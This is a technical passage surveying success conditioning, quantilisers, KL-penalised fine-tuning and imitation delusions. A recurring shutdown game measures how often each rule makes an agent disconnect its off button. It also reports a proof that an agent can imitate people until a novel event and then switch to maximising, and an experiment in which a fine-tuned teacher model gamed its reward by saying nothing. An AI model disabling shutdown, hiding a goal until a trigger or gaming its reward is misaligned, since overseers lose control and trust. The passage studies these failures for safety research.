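Asking for a return above some threshold, instead of an exact return, still does not make the agent maximise expected return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse an agent that imitates only the runs in the top fraction by return. Its policy has the same form as before, with the chance of passing the threshold in place of the chance of hitting the target. In their game with the good and bad actions, the only returns are 0 and 1, so passing a threshold of 1 means earning 1. The agent earns 1 half the time, although it could do so 99% of the time.

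That game also shows that the conditioned agent doesn't maximise any other utility function that depends only on the return, except a constant one, which is consistent with any behaviour. The agent takes the good action half the time and the bad action half the time. A maximiser would always take the good action if its utility function ranked a return of 1 above a return of 0, and always take the bad action if it ranked 0 above 1.

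The agent's choice also depends on which players it imitates. If the recorded players had taken the two actions equally often, an agent conditioned on a return of 1 would take the good action 99% of the time. A maximiser would behave the same way in both cases, because the game and the target would be unchanged.

Conditioning can make an agent worse at its task than the players it learned from if those players were already pursuing different tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that training pools everyone's actions before reweighting them by outcome, which mixes in actions meant for other tasks. In their example, each player pursues one of two tasks that call for different actions, and the resulting agents earn about 13% less than the players.

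### What the improved methods bring back

Researchers have repaired several of these failures, mostly by restoring some part of reinforcement learning. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the rule that the target must fall by each reward received. Instead, the agent's target at every step is the highest return that any recorded run collected from the current situation onwards. In a deterministic environment, this does at least as well as any consistently updated target. In the building, the agent that starts in room A has a target of 0, the highest return recorded from there, and reaches the hall half the time. In the hall its target becomes 1, because players from room B earned 1 from there, and it turns the right way.

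To succeed every time, the agent needs to account for the hall's value while still in room A. Liu and colleagues therefore relabel the recordings, working backwards through each run. Each step's new label is its reward plus either the best return seen from the next situation or the next step's new label, whichever is larger. The runs that went from room A to the hall now have a starting label of 1, even though they earned nothing. Conditioned on a return of 1 at the start, the agent always goes to the hall. For deterministic environments with $H$ steps, Liu and colleagues prove that $H - 1$ rounds of relabelling are enough to produce the best policy that the recorded actions allow.

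Adding a reward to the value of the best continuation is essentially a Bellman backup. Liu and colleagues emphasise that each round uses only returns already in the labels, not optimal values computed in advance. But repeated rounds carry information backwards from the end of the game, as Bellman backups do, so the full method reintroduces most of dynamic programming.

Zhou and colleagues train one network to predict the environment and another to predict the recorded players' actions, then simulate new runs with both. They train the conditioned agent on the simulated runs that beat every recorded one, so the stitching happens in the simulation. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) estimates the probability of reaching a goal and adds a step that maximises that probability. This restores the search for the best result without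 using dynamic programming.

Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both leave random environments as an open problem. In such environments, conditioning on the highest recorded return can lead to bad choices, because that return may have been luck. For example, if an agent following this rule could choose between a certain return of 0.99 and a 1% chance of a return of 1, it would condition on 1 and always gamble.

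Paster and colleagues address luck with ESPER, a method that conditions on average returns. A network sorts the recorded runs into groups, and training penalises any grouping that helps to predict how the environment responded. The groups should therefore reflect the players' actions rather than their luck. Each run is then labelled with its group's average return. In the gambling game, grouping by action gives the safe action a label of 1 and the gamble −2.5, so an agent conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the safe action. These averages are a form of value estimate, which ordinary return conditioning does not use.

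The two kinds of repair have very different effects in the shutdown game, which has a single decision about the button. Some players succeeded with the button connected and some with it disconnected, so Liu and colleagues' rule conditions on success, and the agent still disconnects the button in only 0.1010% of games. If ESPER grouped the games by what Player 1 did with the button, and had enough games to estimate the averages accurately, it would label the games with the button disconnected 0.5 and the others 0.495. An operator who asked for 0.5 would then get an agent that disconnects the button every time.

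## Proofs that conditioning on success is a limited form of optimisation

An agent that conditions on success can fall far short of the optimal policy, but Eysenbach and colleagues proved that it succeeds at least as often as the players it imitates. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) works out how much the agent gains and proves that it exactly solves a more cautious optimisation problem than maximising expected return.

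The result applies to some language model training as well as to Decision Transformers. Developers often generate many answers to a question, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. This is success conditioning, with each fragment of text as an action.

### What the conditioned agent optimises

Write $V(s)$ for the chance that a recorded player in situation $s$ goes on to succeed, and $Q(s,a)$ for the same chance after taking action $a$. The action's advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. In this notation, the earlier formula for a conditioned agent's policy becomes

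$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \pi(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right).$$

An action that succeeds 10% more often than average therefore becomes 10% more common.

How much the agent can learn from the recordings depends on how much the players' choices mattered. Russo calls this action-influence and defines it as

$$I(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2.$$

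It is zero if every action succeeds equally often, or if the players always took the same action. To measure how far a new policy $\pi'$ departs from the players' policy, he uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared proportional change in each action's probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2.$$

Relative improvement is the proportional rise in the success rate when the agent changes its choice only in situation $s$ and then plays as the recorded players did. Russo proves that action-influence, policy change and relative improvement are equal in every situation. Conditioning on success changes each action's probability by the fraction $A/V$, so the average squared change equals the action-influence. The relative improvement is the average of these changes multiplied by the relative advantages, which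 are also $A/V$, so it equals the same average of squares.

In the card game, the coin-flippers win 25% of the time after opening with a diamond and 50% after opening with a heart. Each rate is a third away from their average of 37.5%, so the action-influence is one ninth. If the agent opens with a diamond a third of the time and then flips coins, it wins 41.7% of games, one ninth more than the coin-flippers' average. Russo proves that an agent which conditions at every step gains at least this much, and in the card game it gains seven ninths.

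The optimisation problem covers all situations together:

$$\max_{\pi'} \; \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d_+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) \le \sum_s d_+(s)\, I(s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often the recorded players visit a situation in an average run, and $d_+(s)$ is how often they visit it in an average successful run. The quantity to maximise estimates the gain in the success rate, assuming the agent visits much the same situations as the players. The constraint limits how far the policy may move. For a change of a given size, the gain is greatest when the changes in probability are proportional to the relative advantages, and conditioning makes the two equal.

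Engineers call this kind of limit a trust region. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use to fine-tune language models, is based on the same idea. The engineer chooses how far the policy may move in PPO, whereas the recordings determine that distance in success conditioning.

### When the agent hardly changes

Russo illustrates the main weakness with a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options. One arm succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the recorded players pull each equally often. The conditioned agent pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time and succeeds in 50.005% of games, compared with 50% for the recorded players. The relative improvement is 0.0001, equal to the action-influence. Always pulling the better arm would add half a percentage point, so one round of conditioning closes only 1% of the gap to the optimum.

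In the shutdown game, the action-influence is about one ten-millionth. The two actions succeed almost equally often, as in the bandit, and few players disconnect the button. Conditioning on success closes about one hundred-thousandth of the gap between the recorded players and the optimal policy.

Russo argues that this failure is benign, because exact conditioning never makes the agent worse and engineers can see when it has done little. They can compute the policy change by comparing the two models on recorded successful runs, without playing new games. Since the policy change equals the action-influence, they can also use it to estimate roughly how much the agent has improved.

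A large policy change shows that the agent has improved on the players, but it can still be far from optimal. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' game with a good and a bad action, conditioning raises the success rate from about 2% to 50%, although 99% is possible.

A trained network also only approximates the conditioned policy. Russo proves a limit on the resulting difference in success rate when an action always has the same effect, as when a language model adds a word to a text. The network's success rate then differs from that of exact conditioning by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the network's excess prediction error over a whole run. An excess of 0.02 could therefore change the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. When chance affects what happens next, the bound also depends on how far the agent's situations differ from those in the successful recordings.

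### Why rare actions stay rare

The chi-squared divergence divides the square of each change in probability by the original probability, so it becomes very large when a rare action is made common. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one also increases, but much less.

Suppose players take an action once in a thousand games, and the agent's policy may diverge from theirs by at most 0.1. The agent can then take the action in at most 1.1% of games under a chi-squared limit, and in about 3.7% under a KL limit. If the players take it only once in a million games, the maximum falls to 0.03% under the chi-squared limit but only to 1.2% under the KL limit. Russo proves that as the players' probability $\delta$ of taking the action shrinks, the chi-squared maximum falls in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta}$, while the KL maximum falls far more slowly, in proportion to $1/\log(1/\delta)$.

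The chi-squared limit does let an agent abandon actions easily. If half of the players took some action, an agent can switch to always taking it with a chi-squared divergence of only 1. TRPO, the algorithm that PPO approximates, instead limits the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one, which makes it hard to drop any action the players took.

### Thresholds can help or hurt

Russo's guarantee applies when success is exactly what the operator wants. If runs have graded returns between 0 and 1, engineers can preserve the goal by labelling each run a success with probability equal to its return. The conditioned agent then improves on the players' expected return. However, engineers more often count a run as a success if its return exceeds a threshold.

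A threshold changes the immediate gain in expected return by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}} \times \mathrm{Corr}(A, \tilde A),$$

where $\tilde I$ and $\tilde A$ are the action-influence and the advantages computed with the threshold. A threshold helps if it separates the actions more sharply without changing which ones look good. If the correlation is negative, conditioning lowers the expected return.

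Russo's example has 100 arms, which the players choose equally often. One arm averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 but mostly pay either very little or nearly 1. Suppose these 99 arms all follow a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, which is in the middle of Russo's range. With the faithful labels, the agent chooses the best arm 1.8% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, it does so 3.0% of the time, because the best arm usually exceeds 0.8 and the others usually don't. With a threshold of 0.99, it does so only 0.24% of the time, less than the players' own 1%, because the erratic arms exceed 0.99 more often than the best arm does.

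### Quantilisers

A quantiliser also chooses only from the better part of what others do, but it ranks actions by expected utility instead of filtering runs by how they turned out, so luck in individual runs doesn't affect the ranking. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. She was concerned that a utility function may omit something its designers care about. For example, an agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

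A quantiliser that samples from the best fraction $q$ makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Its expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution (ten times for $q = 0.1$), even if nobody knows in advance which actions are costly. *When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other rule that makes each action at most $1/q$ times as likely achieves a higher expected utility.

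The guarantee is most useful when actions may be much worse than the utility function indicates but not much better. According to the same post, maximising can be better if the harm that the utility function misses is limited and the benefit it misses is not. If both are unlimited, only plain imitation gives any guarantee.

In the shutdown game, the best tenth of the recorded choices contains every disconnection, and the rest are choices to leave the button connected. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) resolves such ties by sharing the remaining probability in proportion to the base distribution. Sampling from this tenth raises disconnections from 0.1% of choices to 1%. At $q = 0.001$, the quantiliser disconnects every time.

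Raymond D's comparison of success conditioning to a quantiliser has a precise basis. Since $Q$ can't exceed 1, conditioning on success makes an action at most $1/V$ times as likely. In the original shutdown game, where about half of the players succeed, it at most roughly doubles any action's probability. But this limit rises as success becomes rarer. When a shutdown is 99.9% certain, the limit is a factor of about 1,000, and the conditioned agent disconnects half the time. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ still disconnects only 1% of the time, because its operator has fixed the limit at a factor of 10.

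MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harm occurs only if an agent takes the same rare action in three successive rounds. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ that chooses separately in each round can make the harm 1,000 times as likely, rather than ten times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to choosing a whole policy for a task with many steps, and treats the unknown harm as a penalty missing from the reward.

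*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would choose an acceptable risk. It warns that lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. It also argues that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that quantilise. MIRI is more hopeful on a related point, arguing that an agent would be unlikely to hand control to a maximiser if doing so were very unusual under its base distribution.

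### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers who fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning often penalise it for departing from the base model. Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the base model's probability of producing text $x$, and $r(x)$ for the reward that $x$ receives. The new model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi'}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

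Without the penalty, the optimal model would produce only the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They cite signs of it in tasks from translation to story generation, where models trained to maximise reward became less fluent and less varied. Better rewards would not solve the problem, because even if one text really were the best, we would not want a model that could write only that text.

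With the penalty, the optimal model is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi'$, and it is smallest when $\pi' = \pi^*$.

The solution has the form of a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for complete runs of an agent and traces the result to earlier work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference.

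Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that training for reward alone ruins a model, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as reinforcement learning with a penalty. This is good evidence that the penalty matters. But by the same equation, a model that performs this Bayesian update also maximises reward minus the penalty. As $\beta$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring text. Conversely, *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong.

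The Bayesian account also doesn't fully describe actual training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet explain why expected reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence.

### The rules compared on the shutdown game

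We can apply the penalty to the shutdown game by using each action's chance of success as its reward, which is 0.5 for disconnecting the button and 0.495 for leaving it connected. A penalised learner multiplies the odds of disconnecting by $\exp(0.005/\beta)$, which is about 148 at $\beta = 0.001$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.0005$.

| Rule | Disconnects the button | Compared with recorded players |
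|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.1% | 1 time as often |
| Success conditioning | 0.101% | 1.01 times |
| Quantiliser, $q = 0.1$ | 1% | 10 times |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.001$ | 13% | 129 times |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.0005$ | 96% | 957 times |
| Maximiser | 100% | 1,000 times |

All these rules start from the same recorded players. Their success rates differ by at most half a percentage point, so an operator would struggle to tell the rules apart by their scores alone.

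The KL penalty can produce almost any rate of disconnection, depending on its weight, $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the learner usually leaves the button alone, but at 0.0005 it disconnects 96% of the time. Success conditioning behaves like a penalised learner with $\beta$ at about 0.5, a thousand times the smaller of those weights.

A weight that is safe in one situation may not be safe in another. At $\beta = 0.03$, the learner disconnects in only 0.12% of games when the chance of a shutdown is 1%. When a shutdown is 50% likely, disconnecting doubles the agent's chance of success, and the same learner disconnects in 81% of games. In that case, the success-conditioned agent would disconnect in 0.2% of games and the quantiliser in 1%.

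The figures for the KL penalty assume that the learner compares average rewards. Suppose an engineer instead reweighted whole recorded games by $\exp(r/\beta)$, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. However small $\beta$ was, this would never multiply the odds of disconnecting by more than 1.0101, because every win would get the same weight, including wins by players who left the button connected and were lucky. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the rule becomes success conditioning. The two methods don't differ in Korbak and colleagues' setting, because a language model writes the whole text itself and each text has a fixed reward. Russo explains that in a game of chance, practical methods of control as inference hold the environment's probabilities fixed and update only the policy, which removes the effect of luck.

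### What an imitator cannot rule out

The comparison assumes that trusted players really disconnect the button 0.1% of the time. Suppose instead that they never do, and the 0.1% reflects a predictive model's remaining uncertainty about them. An agent that always disconnects the button then has a KL divergence of only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats from the model, but an infinite divergence from the trusted players, because it does something they never do. Training a predictor on trusted people makes their divergence from the predictor small, but a penalty that only keeps an agent close to the predictor does not keep it close to the people.

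*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an ideal predictor has this problem. The predictor, $\xi$, uses Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis about the data. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program of length $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The predictor observes trusted people for a time and then predicts what they would do next.

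The proof relies on hypotheses that the data can't test. Take any program that predicts the people well, and add an instruction to start maximising some utility function $U$ once a particular event $E$ happens. If $E$ has never happened, the original program and the altered one have made identical predictions, so no amount of data favours one over the other. The altered program has less weight only because it is longer. Write $K$ for the length of the shortest program that specifies something. The extra length is at most

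$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \ \text{bits},$$

where $v$ is a target value below the best achievable, $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant that covers the code for searching over actions.

When $E$ first happens, the predictor therefore still gives a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the hypothesis that the people will now pursue $U$. A policy that pursues $U$ from then on can exceed the target value $v$, however close $v$ is to the optimum, with a KL divergence from the predictor of at most $\Delta$ bits. This bound holds for the rest of the agent's life, because switching to $U$ adds to the divergence only once. An agent that loses little by waiting can imitate people until something simple and unprecedented happens, and keep its whole KL allowance for that moment.

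More data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem matters in practice only if $\Delta$ is small compared with the divergence that developers allow. Code for a planner might well take hundreds or thousands of bits, so the theorem doesn't show that a lifetime limit of 20 nats is unsafe. But even a strict-looking limit of 0.01 nats per token (a short fragment of text) allows 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens. The danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work rather than proving it.

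A success-conditioned agent starts with the same residual probability, but conditioning multiplies it by at most $1/V$. If half of all runs would succeed, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million rises to at most two in a million. If the operator asks for a result with a predicted probability of one in a million, conditioning could make the same hypothesis certain. This supports the commenter on the shutdown game who worried about requests for unprecedented scores.

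Replacing the KL divergence with another measure could make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that if the limit applies to this distance, only optimal actions become more likely. With a limit of 0.1, an agent in the shutdown game could disconnect the button in 10.1% of games, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of trusted people. A KL limit at least prevents anything to which the base policy gives zero probability.

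### Paying for silence

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by fine-tuning Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model played the student. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats.

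With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in even more replies. It used much of its allowance in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used little of it, because the base model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less reliably, but it used almost all of its allowance trying.

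The transcripts resemble the policy in the proof, which diverges a lot from the base model when it switches to a simple pattern and very little afterwards. A 10-nat limit allows a policy to always produce a behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the teacher in the transcripts stayed within 10 nats of the base model but was more than 10 nats from the people behind the training data.

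When the conversation was twice as long but the allowance stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The behaviour therefore stayed as strange or became stranger even though the divergence per token fell. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85%.

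The experiment was small. Cohen and colleagues did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's most worrying step, that policies become likely under a predictor because they are optimal, since silence is a simple policy whether or not it is optimal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their models were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

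They had first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed weight per token. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. The shutdown game is similarly sensitive to $\beta$, where a factor of two makes the difference between 13% and 96%.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses that are still reasonably probable given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

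For example, suppose three plausible hypotheses put the chance of disconnecting the button at 0, 0.1% and 1%. The lowest probability of disconnecting it is 0, and the lowest probability of leaving it connected is 99%. The imitator therefore never disconnects the button and asks for help 1% of the time.

If the true description of the trusted people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. An agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the people, and it can't do anything they would never do. Enlarging the set can raise the probability that it includes the true description to any level below 1, but it also leads to more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had earlier bounded these requests by proving that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time.

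This imitator cannot be computed exactly, and nobody yet knows a practical approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing their predictions may be progress towards one. They are reluctant to rely on this method where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same plausible hypothesis.

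## Proofs about agents that act on, and retrain on, their own predictions

An agent can choose badly by acting on a model's predictions, even if the model predicts recorded players perfectly. The model has learned what tends to follow when those players choose an action, which may differ from what follows when the agent chooses it. The players may have known something that the recordings omit, or they may have played the rest of the game worse than the agent will. Recordings of the agent's own games can help with both problems, but more recordings of the same players don't.

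### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. Recordings of the game show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

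A model trained on these recordings predicts that the expert will open each box half the time. Once the expert has opened a box, the model predicts with certainty that it contains a prize, and is always right. If a program instead picks the box by sampling from the model, the model is still certain of a prize, but the true chance is one half. This is an auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of something only the imitated expert could see.

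The delusion does no harm in this game, because nobody without the expert's knowledge can do better than guess, but it can lower the agent's return when there is an alternative to guessing. Suppose that the prize is worth 1 and the frog −1, and that the agent can look inside a box first, which reduces its return by 0.1. Looking then gives a return of 0.9 and guessing gives 0 on average, so a maximiser looks. A plain imitator never looks, because the expert never needed to. An agent that compared the predicted results of its options wouldn't look either, because the model predicts a return of 1 from opening either box.

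### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning on an action means considering only the recorded cases in which it happened, while intervening means making it happen regardless of its usual causes. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. If the sprinkler runs mostly in dry months, there is little rain on the days when someone observes it running. Switching it on in a wet month does not stop the rain, so the pavement may be more slippery than the observed days would suggest.

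In the box game, write $\theta$ for the box that holds the prize and $a$ for the box opened. Conditioning gives

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta \mid a) = 1,$$

because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. Intervening, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, gives

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

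because the agent's choice leaves the probabilities of $\theta$ as they were.

The recordings don't determine which formula is right, because they would look the same if someone secretly put the prize into whichever box the player chose. In that case, the agent would also be correct to predict that it was certain to win the prize. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an imitator needs to know what caused the expert's actions.

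They compare the two treatments in a 20-round game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know the best arm starts by choosing at random. If it conditions on its own first pull, the probability it assigns to that arm being the best rises from 20% to 60% before it sees any payout. If the arm then pays nothing, the probability is still 33%, higher than at the start. If the imitator instead treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the missing payout, and the probability falls from 20% to about 8%.

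Two of the three sample runs with conditioning settled on a wrong arm, while all three with intervention were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs is a small sample, but the arithmetic explains the pattern, since with conditioning each pull makes the next pull of the same arm more likely whether or not it brings a reward.

Treating actions as interventions doesn't make the imitator a maximiser. Ortega and colleagues show that under broad conditions the imitator converges to the expert's policy, which in this game pulls the best arm only 60% of the time. It then wins 55% of rounds, while a maximiser that had identified the best arm would win 75%.

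Asking for a particular outcome can also cause a delusion. Suppose the prize is worth 10 in box 1 and only 1 in box 2. If the operator asks for a return of 10, the model predicts that the expert opens box 1 and finds the prize. The agent then opens box 1, but the request does not affect where the prize is, and half the time the box contains a frog. Ortega and colleagues give this as the reason that conditioning on a goal fails in general. It fails for the same reason in the gambling game of Paster and colleagues, where asking for a return of 1 does not affect whether the gamble wins.

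### Removing a delusion

One remedy is to train the agent with the expert present. The agent predicts the expert's next action and takes its own action. The expert then reveals what it would have done in that position. Training penalises the agent for assigning the expert's action a low probability, and the interaction continues from what the agent did. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent trained to convergence in this way treats its past actions as interventions.

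Recordings can't replace the expert here. If the agent opens box 1 but the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording of another game in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't show this either, because the prize in that game was in box 1. Ortega and colleagues consider learning from recordings alone an open problem, which no amount of data can solve without some assumption about what the expert knew.

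Douglas and colleagues prove that the agent does not need the expert if it plays real games and someone retrains the model on the results. In the agent's own games, its choice of box is independent of where the prize is, so half of the boxes it opens contain a frog, and a model retrained on those games predicts a prize half the time. The proof requires someone to hide the prize at random before each game. Douglas and colleagues also tried retraining on a padlock game with a partly hidden code, and the delusion shrank but did not disappear.

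The outcomes must come from the environment, which is a problem for language models that retrain on their own text. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". It then continues the text as if Maxwell were the author, because people who name an author usually know who it is. According to Ortega and colleagues, adding such text to the training data would only confirm the model's delusions. They expect little harm when the visible text already reveals most of what the writer knew.

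### Errors that compound

Even with nothing hidden, an imitator's small mistakes can take it into situations missing from the expert's recorded runs, where it makes more mistakes. Suppose a game has 100 steps, each worth up to 1 point, and a model errs on one step in 1,000 when tested on the expert's runs. About one run in ten contains an error, and an early error may lose all the points after it. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, which here allows a loss of $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$ points. A hundred unrelated decisions with the same error rate would lose 0.1 points on average.

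Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this bound is too pessimistic about how many recordings an imitator needs. They assume that training minimises the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the recorded action. If the expert never randomises and is one of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the imitator falls short of the expert by at most

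$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible return and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The length of a run does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 14,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the imitator loses about 1% of $R$ at most, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof bounds the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at least once during a run, instead of bounding the chance at each step. A run with a departure can reduce the total reward by at most $R$. If the expert doesn't randomise, the chance of a departure is the same on the expert's runs as on the imitator's, so the imitator's visits to unfamiliar situations add nothing to the bound.

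If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows with the length of the run. Doubling the length then doubles the number of recordings needed for a given loss, rather than quadrupling it as in the older analysis. This linear growth also requires the policy to reuse the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If each step has its own policy, the number of candidates grows with the length of the run, and the number of recordings needed again grows quadratically.

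Experts that randomise are harder to imitate, and the loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of recordings must again grow with the square of the run's length, even if the expert can correct the imitator during training. Most agents that condition on success are imitating randomised behaviour, since successful players rarely all do the same thing.

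Compounding errors shrink as the model's predictions improve. Ortega and colleagues point out that delusions persist even when the model predicts the expert exactly, because the model still lacks the expert's knowledge.

### Choosing for a weaker player

In the card game, the success-conditioned agent opens with a diamond only a third of the time. This is because coin-flippers who opened with a diamond seldom completed the set, even though the agent itself would always complete it. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, meaning that the agent chooses as if a less competent agent will make its later moves.

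It resembles a delusion about who is playing. Suppose the recordings include a few experts who always play diamonds and many careless players who often open with a diamond. An opening diamond is then mostly a sign of a careless player, and the model correctly predicts that it will usually lead to a loss. The agent therefore avoids opening with a diamond, even though it would go on to play diamonds, as the experts do.

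Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by how far conditioning on success changes a policy. If $\mathcal{G}(\pi)$ is the policy that results from conditioning $\pi$ on success, then the incoherence of $\pi$ is

$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

For the coin-flippers, the total is about 1.44 nats. This excludes the position after a diamond and a heart, where nobody ever succeeds, so conditioning on success is undefined. The two later diamonds contribute nearly all of the total, at 0.69 nats each.

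The formula covers more cases than the name suggests. A positive $\kappa$ shows that conditioning would change the policy, but the cause need not be a mistaken view of the agent's future play. In the one-round shutdown game, there are no later moves for a weaker player to make, but $\kappa$ is still slightly above zero because disconnecting the button succeeds slightly more often than leaving it alone.

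### Retraining on the agent's own successes

Suppose the success-conditioned agent plays the card game many times, and engineers retrain the model on the games it won. An opening diamond now always leads to a win, because the agent always completes the set, while an opening heart still wins half the time. Conditioning on success therefore doubles the odds of a diamond from 1:2 to 1:1, so the agent opens with one in half of its games instead of a third. Each further round doubles the odds again, raising the share to two thirds, then four fifths, and eventually 99.6% after ten rounds of conditioning in all.

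After the first round, the agent opens with a diamond in a third of games instead of half. That change is in the wrong direction, but the agent wins more often because it plays its later cards better. Its expected return over the first four rounds is 0.67, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.9, compared with 0.375 for the coin-flippers. Incoherence falls from 1.44 to 0.059 nats after one round and approaches zero with further rounds.

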